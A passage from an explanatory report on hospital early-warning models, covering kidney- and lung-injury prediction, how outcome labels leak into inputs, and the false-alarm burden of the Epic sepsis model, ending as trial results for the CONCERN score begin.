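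Vassalotti, an outside critic quoted in Scientific American, objected to the number of false alerts. DeepMind's King replied that about half of them were not real errors, because the patient either developed AKI more than 48 hours later or had just had it and the model's risk estimate was still raised. By that account, a third of all alerts were correct, a third were badly timed and a third were wrong. The reply is only partly convincing, because an alert about an injury that staff have already diagnosed still takes up their time.

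Some of the model's predictive accuracy may also have come from plans that doctors had already made. Billing codes were important inputs, and the code for kidney cancer was among the strongest. Cao suggests that this code may signal an imminent operation to remove the kidney. Creatinine usually rises after such an operation, as the surgeon would already know.

The VA had not put the model into use by the time Cao wrote, and DeepMind had not released it. Outside researchers therefore could not test the original and had to build their own version.

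### The rebuilt model in Michigan

Cao and other researchers at the University of Michigan, who first published this work in 2022, wanted to know how well a model trained on veterans would work elsewhere, because 94% of the veterans were men. They rebuilt a simpler version that DeepMind had also tested, which used boosted trees and had an AUROC of 0.889. They trained and tested theirs on 278,813 stays at 118 VA hospitals, then tested it on stays at the University of Michigan, where half the patients were women. They also made a second version by adding 10 trees, trained on Michigan patients, to the original 160.

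The table gives AUROCs for predictions covering the next 48 hours.

| Outcome | VA men | VA women | Michigan men | Michigan women | Michigan men, 10 trees added | Michigan women, 10 trees added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any AKI | 0.819 | 0.794 | 0.844 | 0.848 | 0.849 | 0.854 |
| Stage 2 or worse | 0.775 | 0.764 | 0.662 | 0.650 | 0.824 | 0.814 |
| Stage 3 or worse | 0.839 | 0.711 | 0.827 | 0.763 | 0.886 | 0.855 |
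| Dialysis | 0.954 | 0.893 | 0.955 | 0.956 | 0.930 | 0.940 |

For any AKI, the model did slightly better in Michigan than at the VA. For stage 2 or worse, its AUROC fell to about 0.65, too low to be of much use. It also overestimated risk at every stage in Michigan. Performance also varied among VA hospitals, with AUROCs from 0.615 to 0.985, although some of that spread probably reflects small numbers of patients.

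The University of Michigan's *An AI model predicting acute kidney injury works* reports that the model did worse for women in both groups of patients. That is true for stage 3 acute kidney injury (AKI), but for AKI of any stage in Michigan, the model ranked risk slightly more accurately among women than among men. DeepMind's original model also did worse for women, predicting 44.8% of their AKI episodes compared with 56.0% of men's.

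A shortage of women with severe AKI in the training data does not seem to be the whole problem, although only 94 women in the entire VA dataset progressed to stage 3. If it were, training on Michigan's women should have improved predictions for women at both sites. The 10 extra trees raised the AUROC for stage 3 in women from 0.763 to 0.855 in Michigan, but it fell slightly among women at the VA, from 0.711 to 0.691.

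The researchers then selected Michigan women who resembled the VA women in age, race, kidney disease and heart failure. The extended model had an AUROC of 0.856 for stage 3 in this group, so those four characteristics do not explain the poor result at the VA. Cao suspects differences in how VA hospitals care for women. The poor result could also be due to chance, because the VA test data probably included only about 20 women who reached stage 3, and the confidence interval for the original model ran from 0.65 to 0.77.

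This tested DeepMind's approach, not its actual model. The rebuilt version used no billing codes and fewer than half as many inputs, and even on veterans its AUROC was 0.07 lower than that of DeepMind's boosted trees. The extra trees are still encouraging for hospitals that want to adapt a model from elsewhere, because a small amount of local training recovered most of the lost performance at stage 2.

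### Moving a kidney model between hospitals

Other studies disagree about how well AKI models work at new hospitals. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model*, tested one across six American health systems and concluded that accuracy is likely to fall, because risk factors differ between patient populations. Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2020), in *Internal and External Validation of a Machine Learning Risk Score*, studied about 500,000 admissions and found that their model had similar accuracy at the hospital that supplied the training data and at others. Its alerts came nearly a day and a half before the event. All three health systems in this study were in Illinois, so their patients and medical practices may have been more alike than those in the other study.

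In intensive care, another group's model still had an AUROC of 0.884 for predicting stage 2 or 3 acute kidney injury when tested on 16,760 patients from 145 units in the United States, the Netherlands and Italy. The review *Artificial intelligence for precision nephrology* calls this the largest external validation outside the VA and reports that the model gave more than 14 hours of warning. That is useful, but well short of the 48 to 72 hours that kidney specialists asked for.

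Lee and colleagues tested predictions at those longer intervals. They trained five types of model at Ilsan Hospital in South Korea, then tested them at a second Korean hospital, in Chuncheon, and on intensive-care patients in Boston. The table gives AUROCs for two of them, a transformer (the kind of neural network behind most language models) and XGBoost.

| Hours before onset | Transformer, Ilsan | Transformer, Chuncheon | Transformer, Boston | XGBoost, Ilsan | XGBoost, Chuncheon | XGBoost, Boston |
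|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.962 | 0.899 | 0.824 | 0.686 |
| 48 | 0.907 | 0.822 | 0.900 | 0.885 | 0.806 | 0.668 |
| 72 | 0.901 | 0.776 | 0.713 | 0.867 | 0.799 | 0.673 |

At Ilsan, the transformer predicted acute kidney injury (AKI) almost as accurately three days ahead as at onset. It lost most of this ability to predict early at other hospitals. With the alert threshold from Ilsan, the 72-hour transformer flagged 93% of the Boston patients who never developed AKI. Its positive predictive value there was 5%, the same as if it had flagged every patient.

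The researchers conclude that deep learning substantially outperforms simpler models at outside hospitals. The Boston results support this, but the Chuncheon results only partly do, since XGBoost beat the transformer there at 72 hours. XGBoost's AUROC in Boston was also suspiciously low, at 0.686 at onset, when creatinine is about to meet the definition of acute kidney injury or has just met it. This may indicate a problem with how the data transferred.

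The researchers' selection of patients probably inflated the accuracy of every model in the study. Patients with AKI had to have stayed at least 96 hours, while the others needed only 24. The median stay in Boston was 1.6 days, so a model could tell many patients with and without AKI apart simply by how much data each had. The 96-hour rule also excluded people who developed AKI soon after admission. Only 4.9% of the Boston patients had AKI, although it affects about half of intensive-care patients. Some of the researchers work for AITRICS, a Korean company.

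They also ran each model every 12 hours over the last three days before onset, as a hospital would. The transformer trained on data right up to onset gave the steadiest warnings. In Boston, its AUROC rose from 0.732 three days ahead to 0.981 at onset. The AUROC of a recurrent network trained specifically to predict 72 hours ahead fell from 0.738 to 0.513, close to chance, just as the injury became obvious. Developers who want an early warning may therefore do better to train on data from patients who are clearly becoming ill than on data from three days earlier, when the signs are faint.

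Evidence from live use is harder to judge. Epic sells a model that predicts hospital-acquired AKI, and researchers at Mass General Brigham found it moderately successful, according to HealthITAnalytics' *Epic Risk Model Moderately Successful at Predicting Acute Kidney Injury*. HealthITAnalytics' *AI Models Accurately Predict Clinical Risks in Multiple Hospitals Using Live Data* reports a more positive result, with models for AKI, sepsis and delirium performing well on live data at three hospitals. *Artificial intelligence for precision nephrology*, a review from October 2026, still identifies a gap in prospective evidence.

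### When the inputs define the outcome

Creatinine is both the main input to most acute kidney injury (AKI) models and the test that defines AKI. In the Danish model of Lauritsen and colleagues, creatinine and the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR) were among the ten most influential inputs. Laboratories calculate eGFR from creatinine, usually with age and sex, so the two inputs are largely the same measurement. The median creatinine reading was 124 µmol/l in admissions with AKI and 76 µmol/l in the others.

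The rebuilt VA model used inputs even more directly tied to the definition of AKI, including the ratio of the latest creatinine to the patient's usual level, the difference between the two, and the patient's current AKI stage.

Suppose a patient's creatinine has risen from 80 to 104 µmol/l since yesterday. The rise of 24 is just short of the 26.5 that counts as AKI. A model that rates this patient as high-risk will probably be right, because a further rise of 3 µmol/l is enough, and ordinary variation between blood tests can produce that. This will count as a successful prediction made some hours ahead. But the kidneys were probably already injured at the time of the alert, and a doctor who compared the two results could have seen the rise.

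This kind of alert can still help, since busy staff overlook small changes in results that are within the normal range. But if serious damage starts about 48 hours before diagnosis, as Lee and colleagues assume, a correct alert 24 hours before diagnosis comes too late to prevent it.

Accuracy also tends to fall the further ahead a model predicts the creatinine rise. One of the older models in Cao's table had an AUROC of 0.872 for stage 2 or worse at onset, 0.795 a day earlier and 0.728 three days earlier. We would expect this decline if the predictions depended mostly on creatinine. It does not prove that the model was only detecting the start of the rise used to label the injury, because any forecast gets less accurate further ahead.

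Researchers can measure the problem by comparing a model with a simple rule based on the latest creatinine and its recent trend. Traditional scores are too weak a baseline. A day before AKI, the Danish model had an AUROC of 0.79, well above the 0.61 for MEWS, but MEWS includes no kidney measurement. Lee and colleagues did not compare their models with any established clinical score.

Doctors are a more demanding comparison because they can also see the creatinine results. In *Deep-learning-based real-time prediction of acute kidney injury outperforms human predictive performance* (Rank, Pfahringer and colleagues, 2020), a model predicted AKI after heart and chest surgery with an AUROC of 0.901, against 0.745 for clinicians. This suggests that a model can extract more predictive information from the record than a doctor does. The surgical setting probably helped, because these patients have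 frequent tests and the likely cause of injury, the operation, has a known date.

### Lung injury and its stand-in labels

Researchers can identify acute kidney injury from a routine blood test. But the diagnosis of acute lung injury (ALI), now called ARDS, depends partly on arterial blood samples, which ward staff seldom take unless they are already worried about a patient's breathing.

Arterial oxygen pressure is of little use for identifying lung injury without the fraction of oxygen the patient is breathing (FiO2). In the data of Lauritsen and colleagues, the median pressure was nearly the same in admissions labelled as ALI (10.5 kPa, or 79 mmHg) as in the others (10.8 kPa). Staff give oxygen until the pressure is acceptable, which hides how badly the lungs are working. A pressure of 79 mmHg gives a PaO2/FiO2 ratio of 375 on room air, which is too high for ARDS, but 158 on 50% oxygen,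 which is in the range for moderate ARDS.

A fingertip sensor can partly replace the blood sample, because oxygen saturation divided by the oxygen fraction gives a rough version of the same ratio. This estimate fails when saturation is close to 100%, because oxygen pressure can then change a lot while saturation hardly changes. Wards also tend to record the oxygen fraction imprecisely, especially for patients on simple masks.

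A ward patient on an ordinary oxygen mask also cannot meet the Berlin definition of ARDS, however damaged the lungs are, because the mask doesn't provide the minimum level of breathing support the definition requires. The recorded onset of ARDS may therefore be when a doctor started the patient on a breathing machine, hours after the lungs began to fail.

The Danish team dated ALI from that moment, the first use of a mask that holds the airways open with steady pressure (CPAP) or also assists each breath (non-invasive ventilation). This label has errors in both directions. A patient whom doctors put straight onto a ventilator through a breathing tube could count as negative despite having the most severe lung failure. A patient who refused the mask would also count as negative.

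Many of the admissions labelled as acute lung injury (ALI) may have been flare-ups of chronic lung disease instead. The median carbon dioxide pressure in venous blood was 6.8 kPa in admissions labelled as ALI and 5.5 kPa in the others. High carbon dioxide is typical of such flare-ups and less typical of early acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS). The difference was much smaller in arterial samples (5.5 against 5.3 kPa), so this evidence is suggestive at best.

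The Danish model predicted ALI a day ahead with an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.73 for MEWS, but its inputs include the readings that lead doctors to choose a mask. Admissions labelled as ALI had a median breathing rate of 20 breaths per minute and a median oxygen saturation of 94%, compared with 16 and 97% in the others. If a hospital bought more machines, or its doctors began using them earlier, more admissions would be labelled as ALI even if patients' lungs were no different. Lauritsen and colleagues tested the model only on Danish patients, and they acknowledge that ALI and AKI both need better definitions.

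A model that predicts the need for breathing support can be valuable if its makers say that is what it predicts. Staff who know which patients are likely to need a mask tomorrow can move them closer to the nurses' station or reserve a bed. But they should not read the score as the probability of ARDS, or begin treatment for ARDS because of it.

### What doctors can do with the warning

Acute kidney injury (AKI) is better suited to prediction than lung injury. Hospitals routinely measure creatinine, which is used to diagnose AKI, and the long delay before it rises leaves time for an earlier warning. Doctors can also respond with inexpensive steps that carry little risk for most patients, even if the alert is false. These include stopping anti-inflammatory painkillers, checking the dose of antibiotics that can damage the kidneys, correcting dehydration and reconsidering scans that need contrast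 dye. Drugs contribute to an estimated 15 to 25% of AKI cases, so a medication review is a sensible first response.

Staff can do less in advance for a patient whose lungs may fail. They can watch the patient more closely, treat pneumonia or remove excess fluid, but they would often do this anyway once breathing became difficult. Breathing support is uncomfortable, and doctors would rarely start it on a prediction alone.

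Sepsis has a more effective treatment than acute kidney injury (AKI) or acute lung injury, because antibiotics act on its cause. However, clinicians often suspect sepsis before a score flags it, whereas a failing kidney causes few symptoms that a nurse could notice at the bedside. The case for predicting AKI depends on warning doctors while they can still prevent damage. According to Cao, alerts that arrive after AKI has begun do not appear to change its course, so a model that mostly detects creatinine that is already rising may be little more useful.

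## How many alarms are false, and what do they cost?

Most alarms from early warning scores are false, especially when a score targets a rare condition. At three hospitals near Boston, the Epic Sepsis Model flagged about six patients without sepsis for every one with it. When researchers evaluated each score instead of each hospital stay, they counted 24 false alerts for each true one. Dismissing a false alert takes a few seconds. False alerts could do much more harm by leading staff to ignore true alerts, give unneeded antibiotics or call critical-care staff away from sicker patients, but researchers have measured few of these effects.

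### Why rare conditions produce so many false alarms

PPV depends on sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, which is the share of patients who have the condition. Sensitivity times prevalence gives the share of all patients whom a score rightly flags. The share it wrongly flags is (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence). PPV is the first share divided by the sum of both:

PPV = sensitivity × prevalence / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

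Tuttle and colleagues tested version 2 of the Epic model on 31,951 stays at the Tufts Medicine hospitals in late 2024. The model ran silently, without refitting to local patients, and a score of 25 or more counted as an alert. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of stays. The model's sensitivity was 62% and its specificity was 87.6%.

Out of 10,000 such stays, 330 involve sepsis, and the model flags about 205 of them. It also flags about 1,200 (12.4%) of the 9,670 stays without sepsis. Its positive predictive value is therefore about 14.5%, with about six false flags for each true one.

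The number of false alarms per true alarm equals (1 − PPV) / PPV. It is also the product of two ratios:

false alarms per true alarm = (1 − specificity) / sensitivity × (1 − prevalence) / prevalence

The first ratio, here 0.124 / 0.62 = 0.2, depends on the model and its threshold. The second depends on how rare the condition is, and rises from 29 at a prevalence of 3.3% to 99 at 1%. At 1%, with the same sensitivity and specificity, the model would flag 62 patients with sepsis and about 1,228 without it in every 10,000, for a PPV of 4.8%, or 20 false alarms for each true one. At Tufts, specificity would have to reach about 98% to bring this down to one false alarm for each true one without missing more cases.

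In practice, sensitivity and specificity also differ between groups of patients. The table gives the Tufts results by age.

| Age | Stays with sepsis | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV | False flags per true one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 0.7% | 35.2% | 99.2% | 22.9% | 3.4 |
| 34 to 69 | 2.7% | 58.9% | 91.1% | 15.6% | 5.4 |
| Over 69 | 7.0% | 67.1% | 67.8% | 13.7% | 6.3 |

Sepsis was ten times as common in the oldest group as in the youngest, yet PPV was lower in the oldest. At the threshold of 25, the model wrongly flagged nearly a third of older patients without sepsis but fewer than one in 100 younger ones. The trade-off was that it missed almost two-thirds of sepsis cases among the young, although there were only 54 cases.

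### What changes when every score counts

These figures count each stay once, but staff have to respond to alerts as they come. Tuttle and colleagues therefore also evaluated individual predictions. Every hour, starting two hours after admission, they took the patient's highest score from the past two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight hours. AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and PPV fell from 14.5% to 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

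The encounter-level figures look better partly because of how researchers choose the scores:

1. They look up when each septic patient's sepsis began and keep the highest score from the eight hours before.
2. They discard that patient's earlier scores, including any false alarms.
3. Patients without sepsis have no onset, so the researchers use the highest score from the whole stay.
4. Half of the patients without sepsis left within 4.7 hours, so they had little time to set off a false alarm. The median stay with sepsis lasted 6.8 days.

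Suppose a patient's score passes the threshold once a day from Monday to Thursday, and sepsis begins four hours after Thursday's alert. In the encounter-level evaluation, this counts as one success and no false alarms. But ward staff would have received three false alarms by Thursday, and would have had no way to tell that Thursday's alert was different.

The bias can also go the other way when patients without sepsis have long stays, as in the Michigan data of Kamran and colleagues.

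The AUROC of 0.62 may understate the model's accuracy. Tuttle and colleagues calculated an AUROC for each hour after admission and averaged them, giving more weight to hours with more patients. This method ignores whether the model gave higher scores soon after arrival, when sepsis is most likely. Since 72% of the sepsis cases began within 12 hours, the later hours also had few cases to rank. Wong and colleagues studied four health systems where staff had refitted the model, and found a prediction-level AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86 for sepsis within four hours. PPV was just as low there, at 2 to 4%.

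### Muting repeat alerts

Many hospitals mute a patient's alerts for some hours after the first one. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting, AUROC fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing. They think early false alarms silenced later true ones. In the first two hours of a stay, 13.6% of scores reached the threshold, compared with 1.7 to 2.9% later.

For example, a false alarm at 1 a.m. might mute a patient's alerts until 9 a.m. If the score rises again at 6 a.m. and the patient develops sepsis at 10 a.m., staff get one hour of warning instead of four.

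Handler and Feied (2021), in *Novel Techniques to Assess Predictive Systems and Reduce Their Alarm Burden*, are more positive about muting, which they call snoozing. They argue it can cut false alarms while catching the same events, and that standard measures don't capture this benefit. A second alert about a patient whom a nurse is already watching adds little, but a prediction-level evaluation may count leaving it out as a failure.

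Both views can be right, depending on what staff do after the first alert. Muting later alerts is fairly safe if staff examine the patient and keep watching, but risky if they dismiss the first alert unread. A hospital could reduce the risk by still alerting staff during the muted period if the score rises much higher.

### Which alarms count as false

Whether an alarm is false depends on how long researchers wait for the event. In two Texas emergency departments, Ostermayer and colleagues counted 7,183 visits with an alert from version 1 of the Epic model. PPV was 7.6% (12 false alarms for each true one) when sepsis had to occur within six hours, and 31.4% (about two false alarms for each true one) when sepsis at any time in the stay counted. But in half of the visits with both an alert and sepsis, the alert came after sepsis had begun. Those alerts counted as true, although doctors probably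 learned nothing new from many of them.

Some false alarms point to patients who need attention. *Sepsis Prediction for the General Ward Setting* describes a silent test in which a score flagged 3,532 stays, only 11% of which involved sepsis. But 29.1% of the flagged patients had a sepsis-related test, treatment or outcome within 48 hours of the first alert. Most of these patients had cultures taken, which shows that a doctor suspected infection but not that the patient was seriously ill. Only 4.7% went to intensive care and 0.6% died.

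A counting rule that credits an alert with every episode that occurs while it is active can favour an alarm that never switches off, as *Forecasting cumulative intraoperative hypotension burden* (2026), which concerns low blood pressure during surgery, points out. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (2020) applied three counting rules to the same scores from the Advance Alert Monitor, a deterioration score used by the American health system Kaiser Permanente. The number of true alerts differed clearly between rules.

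### Staff time and interruption

The time it takes to dismiss an alert is one of the few costs researchers have measured. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (Khan and Schnipper, 2026) cites a large American health system where staff spent about 71 hours a month on 53,106 inpatient pop-ups of all kinds, or roughly five seconds on each.

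Assessing a patient takes far longer. In the Portuguese study cited in *Emergency critical care*, the emergency team spent a median of 35 minutes with each patient. If every flag at Tufts brought such a team, the six false flags for each true one would take three and a half hours of the team's time. That is probably an overestimate, because the Portuguese calls included patients who needed a breathing tube or resuscitation, and a team can leave a well patient sooner. Even so, the staff time a false alarm takes depends mostly on the response the hospital requires.

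The number of alerts also varies widely between scores. Van der Vegt, Campbell and colleagues, in *Using workload capacity indicators to evaluate rule-based early warning tools*, analysed 683,617 admissions to 11 Australian hospitals. Depending on the alert level, NEWS2 produced 1.9 to 5.5 alerts per 100 patient-days, or about 4 to 12 a week on a full 30-bed ward. Between the Flags, an Australian tool, produced 4.1 to 18, or about 9 to 38 a week. NEWS2 had the highest AUROC of the four tools, but Queensland's Q-ADDS had a higher PPV at every alert level and raised fewer alerts.

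The harm from interruptions is harder to measure, and most of the evidence comes from interviews. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for another purpose. In *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system*, users of Epic's sepsis alert said they dismissed it when it interrupted urgent work, when the patient was not theirs, or when they were already assessing the patient for sepsis. These accounts don't show how often an interruption leads to a mistake.

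### Ignored alerts

False alarms do more damage if they lead staff to ignore true ones. Khan and Schnipper cite studies in which clinicians ignored as many as 96% of hospital pop-ups. One of the 22 people they interviewed at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, an information-systems specialist, considered a 20% acceptance rate really good for a pop-up. If staff acted on a random fifth of the Tufts alerts, the effective sensitivity would fall from 62% to 12%. Staff probably choose better than at random, but nobody has shown how much better.

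The Brigham doctors rarely found sepsis pop-ups accurate or informative. They still said alerts for dangerous conditions such as sepsis should be highly sensitive, even if this produces false positives. A member of the committee that approves the alerts said it tended to approve too many rather than too few because it feared missing a case. These views help explain why hospitals keep alerts that their doctors dislike.

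*Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* (Hijjawi and Ssentongo, 2026) reports the views of 80 trainee doctors at a Pennsylvania hospital on a sepsis alert built from fixed rules. Of these, 62.5% reported alert fatigue and 77.5% found the alert unhelpful. The most common complaints were that it flagged patients who clearly did not have sepsis and patients already being treated for it. Only 13.7% of the trainees who received the survey replied, and those annoyed by the alert may have been more likely to respond. A more accurate score would not fix the complaint about patients already being treated, so that complaint matters for any score.

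High response rates are possible. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports on TREWS, a learned sepsis score that raised 31,591 alerts at five hospitals. Staff evaluated 89% of them, 53% within an hour and 73% within three. Reviewers confirmed sepsis in 38% of the evaluated alerts, which is far higher than the PPV at Tufts and may be why staff kept responding. But at the hospital where the interviews took place, TREWS raised alerts only after a sign of organ dysfunction, so some of its accuracy may have come from alerting later.

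*Forecasting cumulative intraoperative hypotension burden* cites an association between exposure to needless alarms and slower responses in hospital monitoring. Alert fatigue could explain this, but wards with many alarms may also have sicker patients and busier nurses. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of ward monitoring, found mainly negative effects of alerts in 30 of 48 studies. In some cases, nurses switched the alarms off.

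### Unneeded tests and treatment

A false sepsis alarm can lead to blood cultures, intravenous fluids and antibiotics. Fluids can harm a patient with a weak heart, and antibiotics can cause allergic reactions, kidney damage and resistant bacteria. A doctor who accepts the alert may also stop looking for the real illness. The Tufts staff never saw the alerts, so any rate of needless treatment there is an assumption. If one in ten of the 1,200 false flags per 10,000 stays led to antibiotics, 120 patients would receive them needlessly.

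The harm from an inaccurate alert depends on how readily clinicians act on it. *Evaluation of Sepsis Algorithmic Alerts Among Hospitalized Pediatric Patients in Qatar* describes an alert that flagged 34.3% of children, although only 5.9% had sepsis. Its AUROC was 0.49, no better than guessing. Clinicians suspected sepsis in only 1.8% of the children. If they had treated every flagged child for sepsis, most would have been treated unnecessarily.

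*Impact of a Sepsis Quality Improvement Initiative on Clinical and Operational Outcomes* reports antibiotic use before and after an American hospital group introduced a standard sepsis screen, with a follow-up blood test called IntelliSep. The share of emergency patients who received antibiotics hardly changed, going from 59.3% to 59.6%. With the test, at least 94.5% of patients in the highest risk band received antibiotics, compared with 40 to 50% in the lowest. So screening doesn't have to increase overall antibiotic use, at least when a second test follows the first. But the unchanged total could hide more unneeded treatment in some patients and less in others.

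### Critical-care staff and beds

A call to the rapid response team may take its members away from other patients. *What Evidence is Available on Rapid Response Systems Across Europe?* found that most studies did not report whether team members had other duties, but in those that did, most members had them. Many came from intensive care, the emergency department or the operating theatre. No study described here measured what happened to the patients they left, so harm to those patients is plausible but assumed.

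There is little evidence so far that alerts send more patients to intensive care. *The Usability of Continuous Monitoring Devices With Deterioration Alerting Systems*, a 2026 review, found that transfers to intensive care fell in 10 of 13 studies and did not change in the other three. Calls to rapid response teams rose in two studies, fell in five and did not change in one. These studies covered continuous monitoring, which can also show staff that a patient is well enough to stay on the ward, so the results may not apply to a sepsis score that uses routine records.

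### When no alert fires

A low score can also falsely reassure staff. At Tufts, 98.5% of patients whom the model did not flag had no sepsis, but this figure was high mostly because sepsis was rare. It affected 3.3% of all patients and 1.5% of those without an alert. Among patients over 69 without an alert, 3.5% developed sepsis, slightly more than the average for all patients.

Nadaf, Bench and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Points of Risk in Registered Nurses' Use*, interviewed 16 nurses at a British hospital and found that junior nurses relied too heavily on NEWS. Interviews cannot measure how many patients this harms. The problem may be worse with a machine-learning score, because a nurse cannot easily see which signs of illness it leaves out.

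### When is an alert worth sending?

Let B be the good that an average true alert does and H the harm that an average false one does. Sending alerts pays off only if PPV × B is greater than (1 − PPV) × H. Rearranged, this becomes:

B / H > (1 − PPV) / PPV

For alerts to be worthwhile at Tufts, the benefit of one true alert would have to outweigh the harm of six false ones, or 24 if every score can trigger an alert. Net benefit weighs the same trade-off using a risk threshold. If a false alert takes five seconds, 24 of them take two minutes, which almost any benefit to a patient would justify. If each one occupies a critical-care team for half an hour, the benefit of one true alert has to justify 12 hours of the team's time.

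A true alert does no good if staff learn nothing new from it, so B is easy to overestimate. If half of the true alerts at Tufts concerned patients already under treatment, each useful alert would come with about 13 useless ones instead of six. H is also unlikely to stay constant, since the tenth false alarm of a shift may do more harm than the first if staff have stopped paying attention.

Hospitals considering a lower threshold should apply the rule to the extra alerts only. When Kotula and colleagues raised the share of flagged observations from 5% to 15%, overall PPV fell from 12.5% to 5.7%. The change added 1,000 alerts per 10,000 observations, of which only about 23 were true. The PPV of these extra alerts was therefore about 2.3%, or roughly 42 false alarms for each true one, compared with 5.7% for all alerts.

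Cost-effectiveness estimates often have to assume how much alerts help patients. *Value of AI in Critical Care Using Real-World Evidence* assumes that a true alert in intensive care lowers a patient's risk of death by 15%. It takes this figure from studies of specialist staffing and remote monitoring, because direct evidence on AI alerts is limited. If the figure is wrong, the estimated value of the alerts will be wrong too. The harm from alerts is not always small either. A trial of kidney-injury alerts, covered in the next section, found signs of harm to patients.

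### Higher thresholds and second checks

Raising the threshold is the simplest way to cut false alarms, but it misses more patients. The model in *Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU* gave only three false alerts for each true one, although 2.8% of its samples were positive. At that threshold, it caught 26.6% of the deteriorations. A hospital can reduce this trade-off by showing staff the score at all times and reserving alarms for the highest values. But *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* notes that staff may overlook a score that appears on a dashboard without an alarm.

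A second check can remove false alarms without losing as many true ones, provided it uses new information. If a nurse reviewed the 205 true and 1,200 false flags from Tufts, kept 90% of the true ones and dismissed 80% of the false ones, about 185 true and 240 false flags would remain. PPV would rise from 14.5% to about 43%, while sensitivity would fall from 62% to 56%.

*Artificial Intelligence-powered tiered early warning framework addressing high false alarm rates* (Wu, Mai and colleagues, 2026) uses software for both stages. It used data from 174,292 emergency visits in China and the United States to predict death in hospital. Sorting patients into risk tiers raised PPV from 9.8–18.8% to 32.5–40.5%, depending on the hospital. Much of this gain probably comes from a stricter threshold for the top tier, which would also miss more deaths. A language model then reviewed the factors behind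 each high-risk prediction and filtered out implausible alerts, which raised PPV by a further 11.5% in external validation. This second stage involves no new examination of the patient, so it is less independent than a nurse's visit or a new blood test.

Kaiser Permanente has nurses review alerts remotely, which can spare ward staff many interruptions. These nurses can see from the record that a patient is already on antibiotics, or that a reading is probably a typing error. In *Incorporating a real-time automatic alerting system based on electronic medical records*, the rapid response system acted on only 14.8% of 7,523 automatic alerts, and recording errors caused about two-thirds of the false alarms. However, someone still has to read every alert, and a remote nurse cannot see mottled skin or laboured breathing.

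Bedside checks can add to nurses' work. In the children's intensive care unit described in *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening*, a nurse had to complete a form after each alert, and the software kept sending alerts until the form was finished. The unit had more than twice as many alerts as it wanted, and routine breathing treatments had set off about 15% of them. Fixing such triggers takes little work and does not require a better model.

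### Matching alerts to the staff available

In *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) start from the number of patients staff can check, whereas hospitals usually choose a threshold for its accuracy and then find staff to answer the alerts. Using records from eight NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals, they simulated a physician assistant who covers 200 patients during a shift. On a clinician's advice, they assumed that an alert raises a patient's chance of being checked from 10% to 60%. Unflagged patients are sometimes checked because colleagues ask for it. If there are more requests than the assistant can handle, the patients left out are chosen at random.

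Suppose the assistant can check 40 patients in a shift. Flagging the 40 riskiest patients leads to about 24 checks from alerts and 16 from colleagues' requests, which fills the shift. If the assistant has time for 60 checks, the hospital should flag 80 patients, because a stricter threshold would leave staff time unused.

When there is time for only 20 checks in a shift, colleagues' requests alone could use them all. For the Epic model, the best policy is still to flag the 16 riskiest patients, so that more of the checks go to patients likely to have sepsis. Flagging nobody would keep the workload within capacity, but the checks would go to patients of only average risk. Flagging many more than 16 would give some of the riskiest patients' checks to lower-risk patients.

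Fixed thresholds that flagged 20% or 40% of patients caught up to 40% fewer sepsis cases in time than the best threshold would have. A hospital with such a threshold would need about 67% more staff capacity to make up the difference.

The Epic model had a higher AUROC than an XGBoost model (0.826 versus 0.806), but XGBoost found 13.1% more sepsis cases on average when only 10 to 30 patients could be checked. This was because XGBoost did better at the strict thresholds needed when few staff are available.

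These are simulated results, and the response rates are one clinician's estimates. Chan and colleagues also assume that requests from other staff are unrelated to a patient's risk, but doctors and nurses presumably ask for help with patients who look ill. The simulation may exaggerate how much those requests crowd out patients with sepsis. A hospital can replace the assumptions with its own figures by running a score silently for a few weeks and counting how many patients staff check per shift.

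## Do patients do better when the alerts are switched on?

In most of the studies described here, patients did better after hospitals switched alerts on, but few of those studies were randomised, and the randomised ones had mixed results. In one trial, deaths fell by about a third when staff could see a machine-learning score based on nurses' behaviour. Another machine-learning score made no difference. A three-item sepsis rule that used no machine learning also reduced deaths. Kidney alerts that were almost always correct did not help overall, and patients at two hospitals did worse.

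### CONCERN, a score based on what nurses do

CONCERN, a score developed by researchers at Columbia University and partner hospitals, is based mainly on what nurses do, while most scores are based on the patient's measurements. Patient Safety Solutions' *New Early Warning System Integrates Nurse Surveillance Patterns* (2025) lists some of the signs of worry that CONCERN uses: a nurse checks a ward patient's breathing every two hours, takes vital signs in the middle of the night, or holds back a scheduled medicine. A nurse who notices that a patient has turned pale may start doing these things well before the patient's blood pressure falls, but a doctor reading the record could easily miss the pattern.

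Boosted trees use these patterns to estimate a patient's risk of deteriorating over the next 24 hours. The software shows a green, yellow or red icon beside the patient's name on the list staff see when they log in, and updates the icon every hour. There are no pop-up alerts, and staff don't have to respond to the icon. Double-clicking it shows the factors behind the prediction.

*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) randomised 74 units at four hospitals in the northeastern United States. Half the units showed the icon, and the hospitals' rules for escalating care stayed the same in both groups. Each of the two health systems ran the trial for a year, between October 2020 and October 2022. The results appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. The table counts each of the 60,893 stays once, by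 the first listed event to occur.

| First event | Icon shown (33,024 stays) | Usual care (27,869 stays) | Adjusted hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 181 (0.55%) | 265 (0.95%) | 0.64 |
| Cardiac arrest | 123 (0.37%) | 128 (0.46%) | 0.84 |
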